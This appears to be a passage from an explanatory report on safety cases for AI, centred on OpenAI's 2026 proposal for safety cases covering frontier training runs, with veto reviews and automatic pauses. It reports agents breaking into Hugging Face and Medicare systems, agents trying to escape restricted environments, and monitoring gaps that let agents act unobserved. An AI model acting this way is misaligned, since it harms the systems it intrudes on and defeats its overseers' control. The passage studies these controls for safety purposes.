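Engineers often set out all this reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI models write them too, voluntarily or because governments require it.

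A safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the home robot that left laundry baskets on the stairs, the main claim might be that it will not leave tripping hazards there. The supporting claims are that a sensor detects stairs, that a fixed rule stops the robot from releasing anything within a metre of them, and that learning cannot alter the rule. The manufacturer would need test results for the first of these and a software inspection for the other two.

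The safety engineer Simon Burton treats remaining doubts as part of the safety argument. In 2023 he and Benjamin Herd examined where uncertainty enters a safety case for machine learning. It may concern the context, since some homes have spiral staircases the designers never considered; the evidence, if the manufacturer tested the sensor on only 40 staircases; or the reasoning, because a basket 1.1 metres from the top step might still trip someone.

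Burton and Herd conclude that developers should go on refining the safety argument after release, as new uncertainties appear. Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter standard, under which no credible new information could change the verdict and developers must show that any remaining doubts carry negligible risk. They don't think most current AI components can meet this standard without guards. Under Burton and Herd's approach, a developer could begin with weaker evidence but would need to be able to act on what it learns later. If the manufacturer discovers the problem with spiral staircases but cannot update or recall the robots, revising the safety case will document the danger without reducing it.

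### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Most safety cases concern a finished product. But on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

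OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already required safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The September guidelines added a procedure for deciding whether such a run may go ahead.

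According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, someone from another team must look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

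The run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This addresses a weakness that the Medicare intrusion exposed, when nobody was reading the agent's records. Unlike the stop signals in Li, Feng and Sun's test, the pause does not depend on the agent obeying.

A model's behaviour can change throughout training, so a safety case for training cannot rest mainly on tests of the finished model. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gains wider access. This applies the weak version of the precondition argument, since OpenAI uses control to make up for what it does not yet know about the model.

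The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover the use of models inside or outside the company. By November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was unsure the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

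Everyone who can veto a run works for OpenAI, which loses time and money when a run stops. The FDA's reviewers do not have that conflict of interest. OpenAI's guidelines give its internal oversight bodies access to the safety case, and auditors enough access to check it, but they do not require an outsider's approval for a run.

Outside reviewers have already found faults in the controls that a safety case would rely on. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after teams of its own agents had tried to escape their restricted environments and exposed flaws that it then fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds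 of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
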